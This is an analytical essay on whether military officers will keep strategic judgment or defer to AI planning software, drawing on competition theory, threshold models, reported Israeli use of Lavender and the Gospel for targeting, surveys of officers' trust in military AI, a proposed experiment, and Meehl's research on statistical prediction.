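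Suppose that experienced officers and a machine planned the same campaigns, that reviewers consistently preferred the machine's plans without knowing who had written them, and that field trials confirmed the result. This would show that machines can judge well, at least about campaigns of that sort, but it could still be wrong to let them decide. Many people would object to software that sentenced criminals even if it were fairer than most judges, because they think a human being should answer for such a decision. Officers would also still have reason to keep their skill, so that they could notice if an enemy jammed the machine or corrupted its data.

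A better machine would make both of these positions harder to hold. If a general's own plan would probably lose a thousand more soldiers than the software's, insisting on a human choice means accepting those deaths for the sake of a principle. Some officers would give way, deciding that the principle wasn't worth those lives without concluding that it was wrong.

How long officers resist planning software therefore depends on why they object to it. Those who think it judges badly should change their minds if a rival wins because of it. Those who think a machine must not be allowed to decide have no such reason to change, but an officer's signature is enough to satisfy their rule, so the rule could survive a rival's success and still leave them with only nominal control. Keeping planning skills is harder for an army, because its officers have to continue making their own plans even when the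 software has already drafted one.

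## Two arguments that resistance will fail

Two arguments predict that officers will lose strategic judgment to planning machines, whatever their reasons for objecting. The argument from competition is that an army that sees a rival win with AI will have to follow. The argument from nominal control is that officers can keep the right to decide but have time only to approve what the machine proposes, so nobody needs to overcome their resistance.

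### Copying the winner

Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition leads states to copy the military methods of the most successful power. No higher authority protects states from one another, so a state that fights less well than its neighbours may lose territory or even its independence. Waltz therefore expected rivals to grow more alike over time. One of his examples is the Prussian general staff, the corps of trained officers who planned the army's campaigns. After Prussia beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the main continental powers and Japan copied it. Their officers presumably had professional pride too, but it did not prevent the copying. Britain and the United States did not follow at the time, which Waltz attributed to their distance from the competition.

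Waltz explained why states want to copy a winner, but not which of them can. Horowitz (2010) set out adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argued that a state needs both the money to buy or build a new technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Some innovations are cheap but still hard to adopt. Horowitz thought that long-established armed groups were less likely to take up suicide bombing, for instance, because their habits were settled. Critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, a security studies forum, replied that a group's size is a better sign of rigidity than its age. The US Army is old and large, so it looks rigid on either measure.

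An army also has options other than copying a rival's innovation. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a magazine notice of Horowitz's book, lists countering the innovation, finding allies and moving towards neutrality. An army that feared a rival's planning software might focus on feeding it false data.

For planning software, money is probably a small obstacle next to what an aircraft carrier costs. The organisational change depends on how officers use the software. Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, in RUSI's *Trust in AI*, a paper from a British defence institute, call the organisation the hardest part of adopting AI for command. They want commanders who can both work with an artificial teammate and challenge it, and they think this requires new training, new careers and a different sort of headquarters. But an army that merely approved the machine's plans would need hardly any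 of this. Its ranks, schools and signature blocks could stay as they were. The easiest way to adopt the software is therefore also the one that gives up the most judgment. (Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen disagree about whether civilians or senior officers usually start major military reforms, but this kind of adoption may not need a reformer.)

### A rule for deferring

The argument from competition is easier to test as a rule. An army's leaders defer to AI when

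**p × L > S + E**

Here *p* is the probability they assign to the rival's AI giving it an edge, and *L* is the loss they would avoid by matching it. On the other side, *S* is the status they would lose by deferring, and *E* is the harm they expect from the machine's errors.

Suppose that L is 100, S is 10 and E is 20. The leaders then defer once they put the chance of a rival's edge above 30 percent. In peacetime they might put it at 10 percent and refuse. If the rival then won a war and they raised their estimate to 40 percent, they would defer even though their own software had not improved, which is an example of competitive deference. Without the cost in status they would have deferred above 20 percent, so on these invented numbers professional identity changes their decision only if their estimate lies between 20 and 30 percent.

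Officers suffer most of the loss of status, but a lost war harms the whole country. A defence minister would therefore treat S as close to zero and want to defer to the machine sooner than the generals do. Officers who think it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide do not fit the rule, because no value of *p* would persuade them.

A rival's reputation can raise *p* without a war. Filler writes in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that China's work on faster decisions has sharpened fears in the United States that hesitation is a liability. He warns that armies in a hurry may field systems before they understand the systems' limits. Haste would then increase the actual harm from machine error while leaders were thinking mainly about the rival.

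The best reply to the argument from competition is that *L* should include only what an army would lose by treating the machine as an adviser. A rival's success with AI is a reason to use AI, but not necessarily to defer to it. An army could match the targeting speed of the Maven Smart System while its officers still chose the campaign plan. If an independent check takes two days in a three-month campaign, the loss is probably small. It would be large only if the rival changed its plans faster than the army's staff could check its own. Nobody has yet shown that an army won a campaign because it deferred to a machine's plan.

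### How one officer can hold up ninety-nine

Officers watch one another, but the rule treats an army's leaders as a single decision-maker. A colonel may be embarrassed to be either the first to let software write a plan or the last to do so. Each time a colleague adopts the software, the next officer loses less status by doing the same, and may also take the adoption as evidence that the software works.

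The sociologist Granovetter (1978) analysed choices of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does, the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to officers.

In a hypothetical group of 100 officers, each adopts the software once a certain number of the others have. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one officer at each number. The officer with threshold 0 adopts the software unprompted. That is enough for the officer with threshold 1, and those two are enough for the officer with threshold 2. The process continues until all 100 have adopted it.

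Suppose an officer whose threshold is 2 replaces the one whose threshold is 1. The first officer to adopt still does so, but nobody else will follow a single colleague, so the process stops with one adopter. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) give the general condition for everyone to adopt. At every stage, the number of officers whose thresholds are at or below the current number of adopters must exceed that number. In the altered group, adoption stops at one officer because only one has a threshold of one or lower.

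An observer would probably describe the first army as enthusiastic about AI and the second as firmly attached to human judgment, though they differ by one officer. Granovetter warned against inferring people's dispositions from what a group does. The second army's resistance could last for years and then collapse within weeks. If a general ordered just one more officer to use the software, there would be two adopters, both officers with threshold 2 would join, and the rest would follow. A rival's victory that lowered everybody's threshold by one would have the same effect. Most of these officers would join because enough others had, without changing their minds about machines very much.

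The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured officers' thresholds. Real armies are also less sensitive to single individuals than this example, because people do not follow their thresholds exactly. In Macy and Evtushenko's model, each person had some chance of acting too early or too late and could change back. An average error rate of about 3 percent removed most of the sensitivity to single individuals. By their formula, an officer who is one adopter short of the threshold has about a 45 percent chance of adopting anyway in each round, so the altered group would not stay stuck for long.

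This makes an army's resistance less likely to depend on one colonel, but it does not make resistance safer. Macy and Evtushenko also found that a little randomness could start a cascade in groups that otherwise had too few people willing to go first. In an army, one major trying the software out of boredom might be enough. Rank also matters, because one order from a chief of staff, for or against the software, can outweigh any number of examples. The model therefore fits the informal habits of planning staffs better than it fits official policy.

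### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The argument from nominal control does not depend on there being a rival. Its main evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that evidence concerns targets rather than campaign plans. Sylvia (2025) describes how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used a system called the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to suggest buildings and other sites, and one called Lavender to help identify people. A *Washington Post* investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reports that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could changing phone numbers often.

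The Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day. By mid-December 2023, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets there, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

In April 2024, the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published the accounts of six intelligence officers, which the AI Incident Database reproduces as *‘Lavender’* (2024). The officers said intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred Lavender selections by hand about two weeks into the war and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only check left was whether the target was a man. A senior officer,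 B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The IDF (2024) rejects this account. It says that an analyst always identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it and an operational commander decides whether to strike. Its rules forbid relying on either system alone, and the IDF describes Lavender as a database rather than a list of people to attack. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war-crimes researcher Elliott (2024) thought that both accounts could be true, because the IDF was describing how the process should work and the officers were describing how people used it in the first weeks. He noted that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20 seconds.

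Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin challenge the figure more directly in a footnote, where they cite the *Post* investigation and call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". The *Post* reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. But it also reported that the army had cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people with no confirmation, and that at times the only check was that the target was male, the same check B. described. The 20-second figure is therefore probably a poor guide to Israeli targeting as a whole, but a believable account of one officer's work on junior suspects. It also leaves out the separate assessment of civilian harm that B. said still had to follow. All the officers who described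 these practices spoke anonymously.

If B.'s account is accurate, he was deferring to Lavender. His check could have led him to reject a target who was a woman, but not a man Lavender had wrongly marked, such as a civil defence worker or someone using a militant's old phone. B. defended the practice. He trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said the machine "did it coldly". An officer can defer because he doubts human judgment, including his own.

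### Volume, speed and who still decides

Commanders in a hurry would shorten the checks because thorough ones take so long. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak. The *Post* put the staff of the IDF's target centre at about 300 soldiers. If all of them had spent eight hours a day vetting those names, they would have needed about eleven weeks at five hours a name, or about 40 minutes at 20 seconds a name.

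The haste began before Lavender was widely used, however. Israel announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the air campaign, or 36 an hour. Elliott guessed that ten military lawyers were on duty at any one time, which would have given each about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment below Elliott's article that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target in a large war. Israel had also approved some of the sites before the war. But by +972's account, the army did not authorise sweeping use of Lavender until more than a week after those 100 hours, so the demand for speed came from people, who later used Lavender to meet it.

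People also decided how far to trust the machine. Sir David Omand, a former head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, said in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024) that if things are going wrong, it is because "human beings have the wrong rules". According to +972, commanders chose to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, accepted an error rate of one in ten and lowered the score needed for an attack on days when targets ran short. In making these large judgments about risk, commanders exercised the discretion that analysts such as B. had lost.

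Filler describes a general defence of this arrangement, whose supporters hold that when machines act too fast for anyone to intervene, commanders can still exercise control by setting the rules and limits beforehand. This is more convincing for strikes, where a commander who sets the rules for a thousand of them has made the main decision, than for campaign plans. A commander who gives a machine an aim and a limit on casualties, then accepts its plan, has handed over most of a campaign commander's job.

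The best reply to the argument from nominal control is that campaign headquarters make few decisions of that size and often have weeks for each, so they do not face the volume of cases that reduced B. to a rubber stamp. The legal scholar Shereshevsky (2026) writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that writers on military AI often assume rubber-stamping without evidence, and an experiment he ran with two colleagues found no automation bias. Nominal control over campaign plans is therefore far from inevitable. It would become more likely if software let headquarters rewrite the plan every day instead of every few weeks, because the commander's workload would then be closer to B.'s.

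Targeting software may also affect strategy without recommending a strategy. The *Post* reported that Israel's stock of targets ran low early in the war and that the Gospel refilled it, so the bombing could continue without pause. An air force that runs out of targets has to stop and ask what more bombing would achieve. Shereshevsky similarly worries that AI removes a limit on armies, which have often held back partly because they could not find every lawful target. He admits that nobody knows whether Israel would have destroyed much less without the software. If he is right to worry, generals could keep formal authority over every decision but lose an occasion to consider the most important one, whether to keep bombing.

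### How Unit 8200 dealt with its sceptics

The *Post* also describes officers who resisted AI and lost. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps, had prized individual reasoning, and a junior analyst could go over a superior's head to warn senior commanders. Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, had written a book calling people a "bottleneck" in finding and approving targets. Three people told the *Post* that he and other intelligence leaders cut the number of Arabic specialists, closed some groups that did not work on data mining and removed several leaders they considered resistant to AI. One of the three said that engineers and other technical staff made up 60 percent of the unit by October 2023, double the figure a decade earlier.

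Israel made this change without a rival's victory to force it, and saw itself as ahead. Sariel had the support of Kohavi, then the chief of staff. The officers who resisted were defending expert judgment, but their superiors controlled appointments, much as Bacevich's account of the US Army would suggest. Two former senior commanders now say the emphasis on AI is partly why Israel was surprised on 7 October. They may be motivated by old grudges, and intelligence services failed to foresee attacks long before they had AI. Still, the case is evidence that an armed force's leaders can overcome resistance from their own experts. However, these experts were intelligence officers, and no one has yet overcome resistance from an army's campaign planners in this way.

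### Where the three views part

Whether officers' reluctance holds, collapses after a rival's success or survives only in form depends on facts that people dispute.

Officers may distrust AI because they doubt its accuracy, or out of principle or pride. Good results should weaken such doubts more easily than they weaken principle or pride, so it matters whether officers still distrust the software after seeing proof that it is more accurate than their colleagues.

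It is also unclear whether concern for status delays adoption at all. If it does, we would expect officers to adopt software for planning campaigns more slowly than equally reliable software for scheduling fuel deliveries, since few of them were promoted for scheduling fuel well. But that difference would be hard to interpret, because campaign plans are also harder to check than fuel forecasts. And under the adoption rule, even real concern for status could make no difference if the fear of losing a war were much greater.

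Armies would also have to agree on what counts as proof of a rival's advantage. A country that wins with AI may have won because it had more shells, better soldiers or a weak enemy. Sceptical officers could cite any of these to argue that AI contributed little, while an impressive exercise might be enough to convince a worried minister. For resistance to collapse, the evidence would have to be clear enough to convince even officers who do not want to believe it, or the government would have to be willing to overrule them.

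The last dispute is over whether rival militaries are also reluctant to defer to AI. If Chinese and Russian generals guard their own judgment as closely as American ones do, there may be no rival deferring to AI for others to copy. Competitive deference might still occur, because it depends on what an army believes about its rival. Two armies could each start deferring to AI because each wrongly thought the other already did.

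## Whether officers distrust AI advice: surveys and experiments

Since 2023, researchers in several countries have asked officers and cadets how far they trust military AI, or watched what they did with its advice. Most participants were wary, but as a group they did not reject AI. Many became less wary when they could see the evidence behind the advice or heard that its source had passed thorough testing. But nearly all the tasks were tactical, and none of the studies measured professional identity, so they are better evidence of whether officers distrust AI than of why.

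### Strike advice from a machine or an analyst

The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, the political scientist Michael Gross, and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech. They built a close copy of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve simulated strikes. Some participants received intelligence from human analysts and others from the AI system.

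Participants approved strikes more readily on a human analyst's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. When the researchers supplied more detailed information, the difference disappeared. (A reader who went through the paper's figures, commenting on a post by the security writer Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, says that the fuller version added three pieces of source data to each scenario.)

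This seems to conflict with the account of the Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. But he was reviewing dozens of targets a day for commanders who wanted more, while the participants were answering a survey. Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether the participants took more care because researchers were watching. People may well distrust a machine when they have time to think and still approve its proposals when they are busy.

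The experiment is also weaker evidence of wounded pride than it first appears. Civilian experiments on algorithm aversion often make people choose between a machine's judgment and their own, but here the participant made the decision in both cases, and the machine replaced an analyst. Someone who prefers the analyst may simply think the analyst is right more often. The effect of more information fits this explanation, since evidence should reduce doubts about accuracy.

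Fuller information may also have helped because it gave officers back the part of the work they value. An officer who receives only a verdict can just accept or reject it, but one who also receives the source data can assess the target himself. The published results do not distinguish between the two explanations, which have different consequences for planning software. A good track record would win over officers who only want proof of accuracy, but officers who want to do the judging would need software that shows its reasoning and leaves them time to examine it.

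### West Point cadets and the unfamiliar aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tested whether advice would change people's minds. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

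The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public. (The paper's text gives 6.5 percent of trials against 11.6, and its summary tables give 14 against 23, without explaining the difference.) The cadets responded about equally to AI and human advisers, changing their answers in 6.5 percent of trials with AI advice and 6.1 percent with human advice, a gap that could easily be chance. Claims about testing mattered more. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing.

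In the easier trials, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent and the public in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

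The evidence for aversion looks doubtful because the table seems to include nearly every easier trial with AI advice, not only those in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, as the paper describes. The 236 cadets did five easier trials each and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them, which makes roughly 520 trials, and the table covers 516. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice, and the reported rejection rate of 44 percent would be much too high.

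The finding on automation bias is sounder, because a participant had to change an answer to count as following wrong advice. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Skill may explain part of this gap, since people who can do a task have less reason to take advice on it. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent, which is close to guessing when there are only two answers. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though the three years between the two surveys leave some doubt.

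*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers acted as gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, who might be carrying a rifle, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the right nor the wrong labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions.

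Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyesight enough to ignore the software. People who ignore advice avoid its errors as well as its benefits, so this is neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias. A campaign planner cannot check a machine in this way, because nobody can see on a screen whether an enemy government will give in once its bridges are down. The cadets in both countries also had no record as commanders to protect, and officers are not promoted for recognising rifles.

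### What future generals would trust

Officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges have much more to lose, because the services pick their generals and admirals from among them. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a survey of officers at both colleges in October 2023. Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the Army War College, had already described the survey in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, which gives the sample as nearly 100 officers and more than 800 ratings. It was a convenience sample, so it does not represent the US military as a whole.

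Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions that vary randomly in several features at once, so that a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a war against a major power. The descriptions varied in precision, autonomy, purpose, civilian casualties, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, type of platform and which other country had adopted the technology. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a 0-to-1 scale where 0.5 is neutral.

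Trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. Precision mattered slightly more: trust averaged 0.70 at the highest level and 0.59 at the lowest. Civilian casualties had the largest effect, with trust falling to 0.47 at the worst level. An earlier survey found that the soldiers who direct air strikes preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, but in this study the platform made no clear difference.

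Lushenko stresses the officers' scepticism, but their trust in even fully autonomous systems was above neutral. They also trusted systems under full manual control less than those with shared control. If they had mainly wanted to protect their own role, they would probably have trusted manual control most.

The features varied independently, so the precision and casualties described do not fully explain the officers' dislike of full autonomy. Something else contributed, perhaps legal concerns, fear of surprises or pride. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but this response was not typical. On average, moving from the lowest to the highest precision raised trust by 0.11, more than offsetting the 0.09 reduction from full autonomy. The offset was less clear for strikes, where officers distrusted autonomous systems more. The survey therefore suggests that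 most officers' reluctance would weaken if a machine proved accurate, at least for the systems described.

Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the systems in the survey were not campaign planners. The officers read that US Army forces had adopted "a new AI-enabled military technology", and then learned whether it operated on the ground, in the air or in space and how many civilians it killed. Most probably pictured a weapon or a drone. In 2024 Lushenko described the survey as a study of trust in machines on the battlefield. In the later paper he argues that senior officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war, and suggests that anyone who disagrees should repeat the survey with strategic scenarios. He cites research by Miron and colleagues, who found that senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College weighed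 much the same factors for tactical, operational and strategic decisions. That makes his argument more plausible, but officers may weigh similar factors at every level and still be much less willing to hand over strategic decisions.

Lushenko's other experiment at the two colleges that month did distinguish between tactical and strategic decisions. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023) describes how he gave four groups of officers scenarios in which AI helped with one kind of decision or the other, overseen by either people or machines. A fifth group read a scenario that specified neither the kind of decision nor the type of oversight. Compared with that group, trust in AI used for strategic decisions was 18.8 percent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 percent lower under human oversight.

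This is the best evidence so far that officers are especially wary of AI in strategy. They were wary even when people remained in charge, so a rule that a person must decide doesn't easily explain their wariness. But they may have thought AI was worse at strategy than at finding targets, as it probably was in 2023. An officer who thought so would have given the same low score as one who wanted to keep strategy for himself.

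Surveys of younger people do not settle the matter. In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the war college students did and were more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it helped the mission. This may be because they had no status as planners to lose, or because they had never seen a weapon hit the wrong house. The West Point cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study, however, were warier than civilians of their own age on the central question of accuracy. On balance, they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

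### Hearing that a rival has it too

Lushenko expected officers to trust a technology more if an adversary had adopted it. Some descriptions named China or Russia as the other user, and the rest named France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia. Which country was named made no significant difference to trust, which stayed at around 0.65. Some officers said they felt less confident when an adversary had the technology. One reasoned that if China used the technology, it might also have worked out how to counter it.

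This is only limited evidence against competitive deference. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect: with six countries and a little over 800 ratings, each country appeared in only about 140 descriptions. The question also concerned trust, which Lushenko defines as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably. An American officer can learn little from a Chinese purchase about whether an American system works. That officer might consider the system unreliable and still want the army to buy it, for fear of falling behind.

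More important, the descriptions mentioned rivals adopting AI but never winning a war with it. Armies often buy equipment that performs worse than they expected, so adoption alone should not greatly change an officer's estimate of the advantage AI brings. A short war that China won with AI-drafted plans would be much stronger evidence.

In Lushenko's 2023 article, officers who believed the United States had to adopt AI because other countries were using it, or else lose an arms race, tended to trust it more. This seems to conflict with the null result in the conjoint survey, but it is a correlation between two opinions, and enthusiasm for AI might make people worry about an arms race rather than the other way round. The conjoint survey is better evidence about cause because it varied the information at random, although it tested only the effect of news of adoption.

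Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's General Staff Officer course in 2023 and 2025 for *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*. The officers had typically served ten to fifteen years. One of their main arguments for accepting military AI was that adversaries, meaning Russia, already used it. Most still wanted people involved in decisions, but in the autumn of 2025 the majority wanted AI used as widely as possible, and some of that majority argued that limits would only give the enemy an advantage.

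These officers were closer to campaign planning than any cadet, and some of them specifically welcomed AI that could model options and risks. Finland also shares a long border with Russia, which may matter more than its officers' professional culture. But the survey's wording encouraged agreement. Its questions assumed that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, so officers who would have hesitated to go first did not have to say so. The reasons officers gave may also not be what shaped their opinions, since Russia's use of AI is a more respectable reason to give than personal interest.

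### Support without trust

In a 2023 experiment, Lushenko asked officers whether they trusted and supported each use of AI. Support for tactical AI under machine oversight was about 6.5 percent higher than in the comparison group, and significantly higher than officers' trust in it. In the War College podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko said that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust". He blamed a belief among the highest-ranking officers that AI will change war and that the United States must use it to stay ahead.

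If he is right, low trust is a poor predictor of resistance. An officer could tell a researcher that the software is unreliable and then use it because the chief of staff wants officers to use it. Officers might then keep expressing reluctance without acting on it. But support for strategic AI under machine oversight was 18.3 percent lower than in the comparison group, almost as large a drop as in trust. Officers did not endorse every machine they distrusted, at least in an anonymous survey with no superior present.

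Only the wargames that Wilcox and Metcalf describe came close to campaign planning. In the game on 18 July 2025, where a player defended a flawed plan because the machine had approved it, students on a course for army theatre staffs were working on a Pacific scenario. They used Donovan, a Scale AI system running the language model GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged the team from using it because of problems in earlier games. Once the organisers allowed it, the players immediately turned to it for a solution, and Wilcox and Metcalf report that the resulting plan nearly made the team lose.

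The players showed little sign of guarding their jurisdiction. They were on a course to learn planning, and they asked a machine for a plan at the first opportunity. But the team discovered that it lacked the resources for the plan, and only one player reportedly defended the machine. No second team received the same bad plan from a human colleague, so it is impossible to tell how much of the delay in abandoning it came from trust in a machine and how much from ordinary reluctance to abandon a plan.

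An exercise on 1 July 2025 had a different result. Army strategists on their basic course drew up a policy for responding to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final version was much less aggressive than GPT-4o's first recommendation, so they clearly used their own judgment on that point. But they never considered Taiwan, and GPT-4o's output didn't mention it either, because it was in neither the scenario nor the students' papers. Officers can reject a machine's proposal and still let its output limit which questions they consider. However, Wilcox and Metcalf, who used GPT-4o for the exercise, were arguing against handing command to machines, and the model was already old by then.

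### The missing question about identity

Kahn and colleagues measured cadets' knowledge of AI and whether they could program. Lushenko recorded officers' education and their beliefs about morality and the use of force. The researchers in these studies did not ask how much of an officer's sense of worth rests on being good at planning, or check whether those who cared most about it were the least willing to use a machine's plan.

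Researchers could not establish why officers object to AI advice just by asking them. A colonel who dislikes planning software because it makes colonels less important will probably say that it is unreliable, and may believe it. Researchers would have to infer the motive from what officers do when the software is reliable, when the work carries less prestige, and when someone else produces the same plan.

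None of the controlled studies tested a campaign plan. Their questions were about aircraft, strikes, a stranger with a phone, or AI in general. The wargames involved larger plans but had no control group. The evidence that accuracy and information readily persuade officers therefore comes from tasks that few officers' careers depend on.

### An experiment that could separate the motives

A decisive experiment would need a fair record of how well the machine plans. Researchers could give ten invented campaigns to planning software and to teams of experienced officers, then have reviewers judge the plans without knowing where they came from. If the software and one of the teams did equally well, the researchers could then present both to officers as advisers with the same record.

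The participants should be staff college students who have already worked as planners. Some weeks before the experiment, they would fill in a questionnaire about what makes a good officer that lists planning alongside qualities such as courage, care for soldiers and technical skill. This would measure how central planning was to each officer's professional identity before anyone mentioned AI.

Each officer would then work through several short problems in the same way:

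1. The officer drafts an outline plan alone.
2. The officer receives another plan, supposedly from the machine or from the human team, along with that adviser's record. The plan itself is identical in both cases. (The researchers would have to mislead some officers about its origin and tell them afterwards.)
3. The officer says how good the adviser is, which shows whether the record was convincing.
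4. The officer keeps the original plan, adopts the other one or combines them.
5. The officer says whether the adviser's next plan should take effect automatically unless somebody objects.

Half the problems would call for a campaign plan. The other half would call for a schedule to supply a surrounded division, so that lives depended on both kinds of work but only one carried much prestige. The researchers would need to make the two equally hard to check. The possible motives would then lead to different behaviour:

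| Reason for reluctance | Expected response to the machine |
|---|---|
| Doubt about its accuracy | Officers who believe its record use its plans as readily as the human team's |
| A principle that a person must decide | Officers take its advice on both kinds of work, but refuse to let its plans take effect automatically |
| Professional identity | Officers accept its supply schedules but resist its campaign plans, above all those who rated planning as central to being an officer |

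Real officers would probably have mixed motives, so the useful result would be the size of each effect. If officers accepted the machine's campaign plans 20 percentage points less often than the team's, but accepted supply schedules from both equally often, about 800 decisions would usually be enough to detect the difference. That would take 200 officers judging four problems each, or somewhat more officers, because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 3,100 decisions. Lushenko's sample of nearly 100 would be too small to detect either.

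To test competitive deference, the researchers would divide the officers into three groups. The first would be told nothing about a rival, the second would be told that a rival had adopted planning software, and the third would be told that a rival had just won a war with it. If the third group adopted more of its own machine's plans than the others did but rated the machine no higher, the likely reason would be fear of the rival.

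Half the plans should also contain a serious mistake, such as requiring more transport aircraft than the force has. Officers who adopt the good plans and catch the bad ones are still using their judgment, however often they agree with the machine. If they approve both at the same rate, they control the decision in name only. The comparison with the human team would show whether officers check a machine less carefully than colleagues, and the comparison between groups would show whether news of a rival's victory makes them stop checking.

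The experiment could not reproduce the fear of losing a real war or the exhaustion of headquarters staff in their third week of operations. Half a day is also very little time to prepare a campaign plan. Researchers could address some of these limits by repeating the test during a long staff exercise, with nightly deadlines and a general expecting the plan by morning.

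## Why experts reject statistical rules that beat them

Since the 1920s, researchers have been comparing formulas with experts in professions outside the military. The formulas have a long record of accuracy, but most of the experts kept using their own judgment. Nobody has yet run such an experiment on officers.

### Meehl's count

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared the clinical method of forecasting, in which an expert weighs the facts about a person and makes a judgment, with the statistical method, in which a clerk enters those facts into a fixed formula. Meehl found 16 to 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counted, most of them about who would do well in training, reoffend or recover from a severe mental illness. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*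 reproduces Meehl's conclusion that the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better in all but one study.

The experts usually had more information than the formula used. In one of Meehl's studies, counsellors predicted the grades of new students at Minnesota. The formula used only school rank and an aptitude test. The counsellors had both of those, more test scores, an eight-page form each student had filled in, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

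Later research mostly supported Meehl. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, summarised 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. They counted a clear win only when the gap was at least as large as the difference between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, the formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were roughly ties. The experts' eight wins had nothing obvious in common, and neither experience nor training made much difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the full report, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent.

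In nearly half the studies, the formula and the experts tied. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because a formula costs less, which is reasonable for a college processing thousands of applications. Cost is a weaker argument for taking a decision away from a general, because a general's salary is a tiny part of the cost of a war.

### Same facts, different forecasts

Kuncel (2013) describes a consistent finding of earlier reviews that helps explain how a formula can match people who know more. People are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. In a case Meehl reported, skilled readers of case files rated particular features of each client well enough that a crude formula could use the ratings to predict who would improve. When the same readers made the overall prediction themselves, they did no better than chance.

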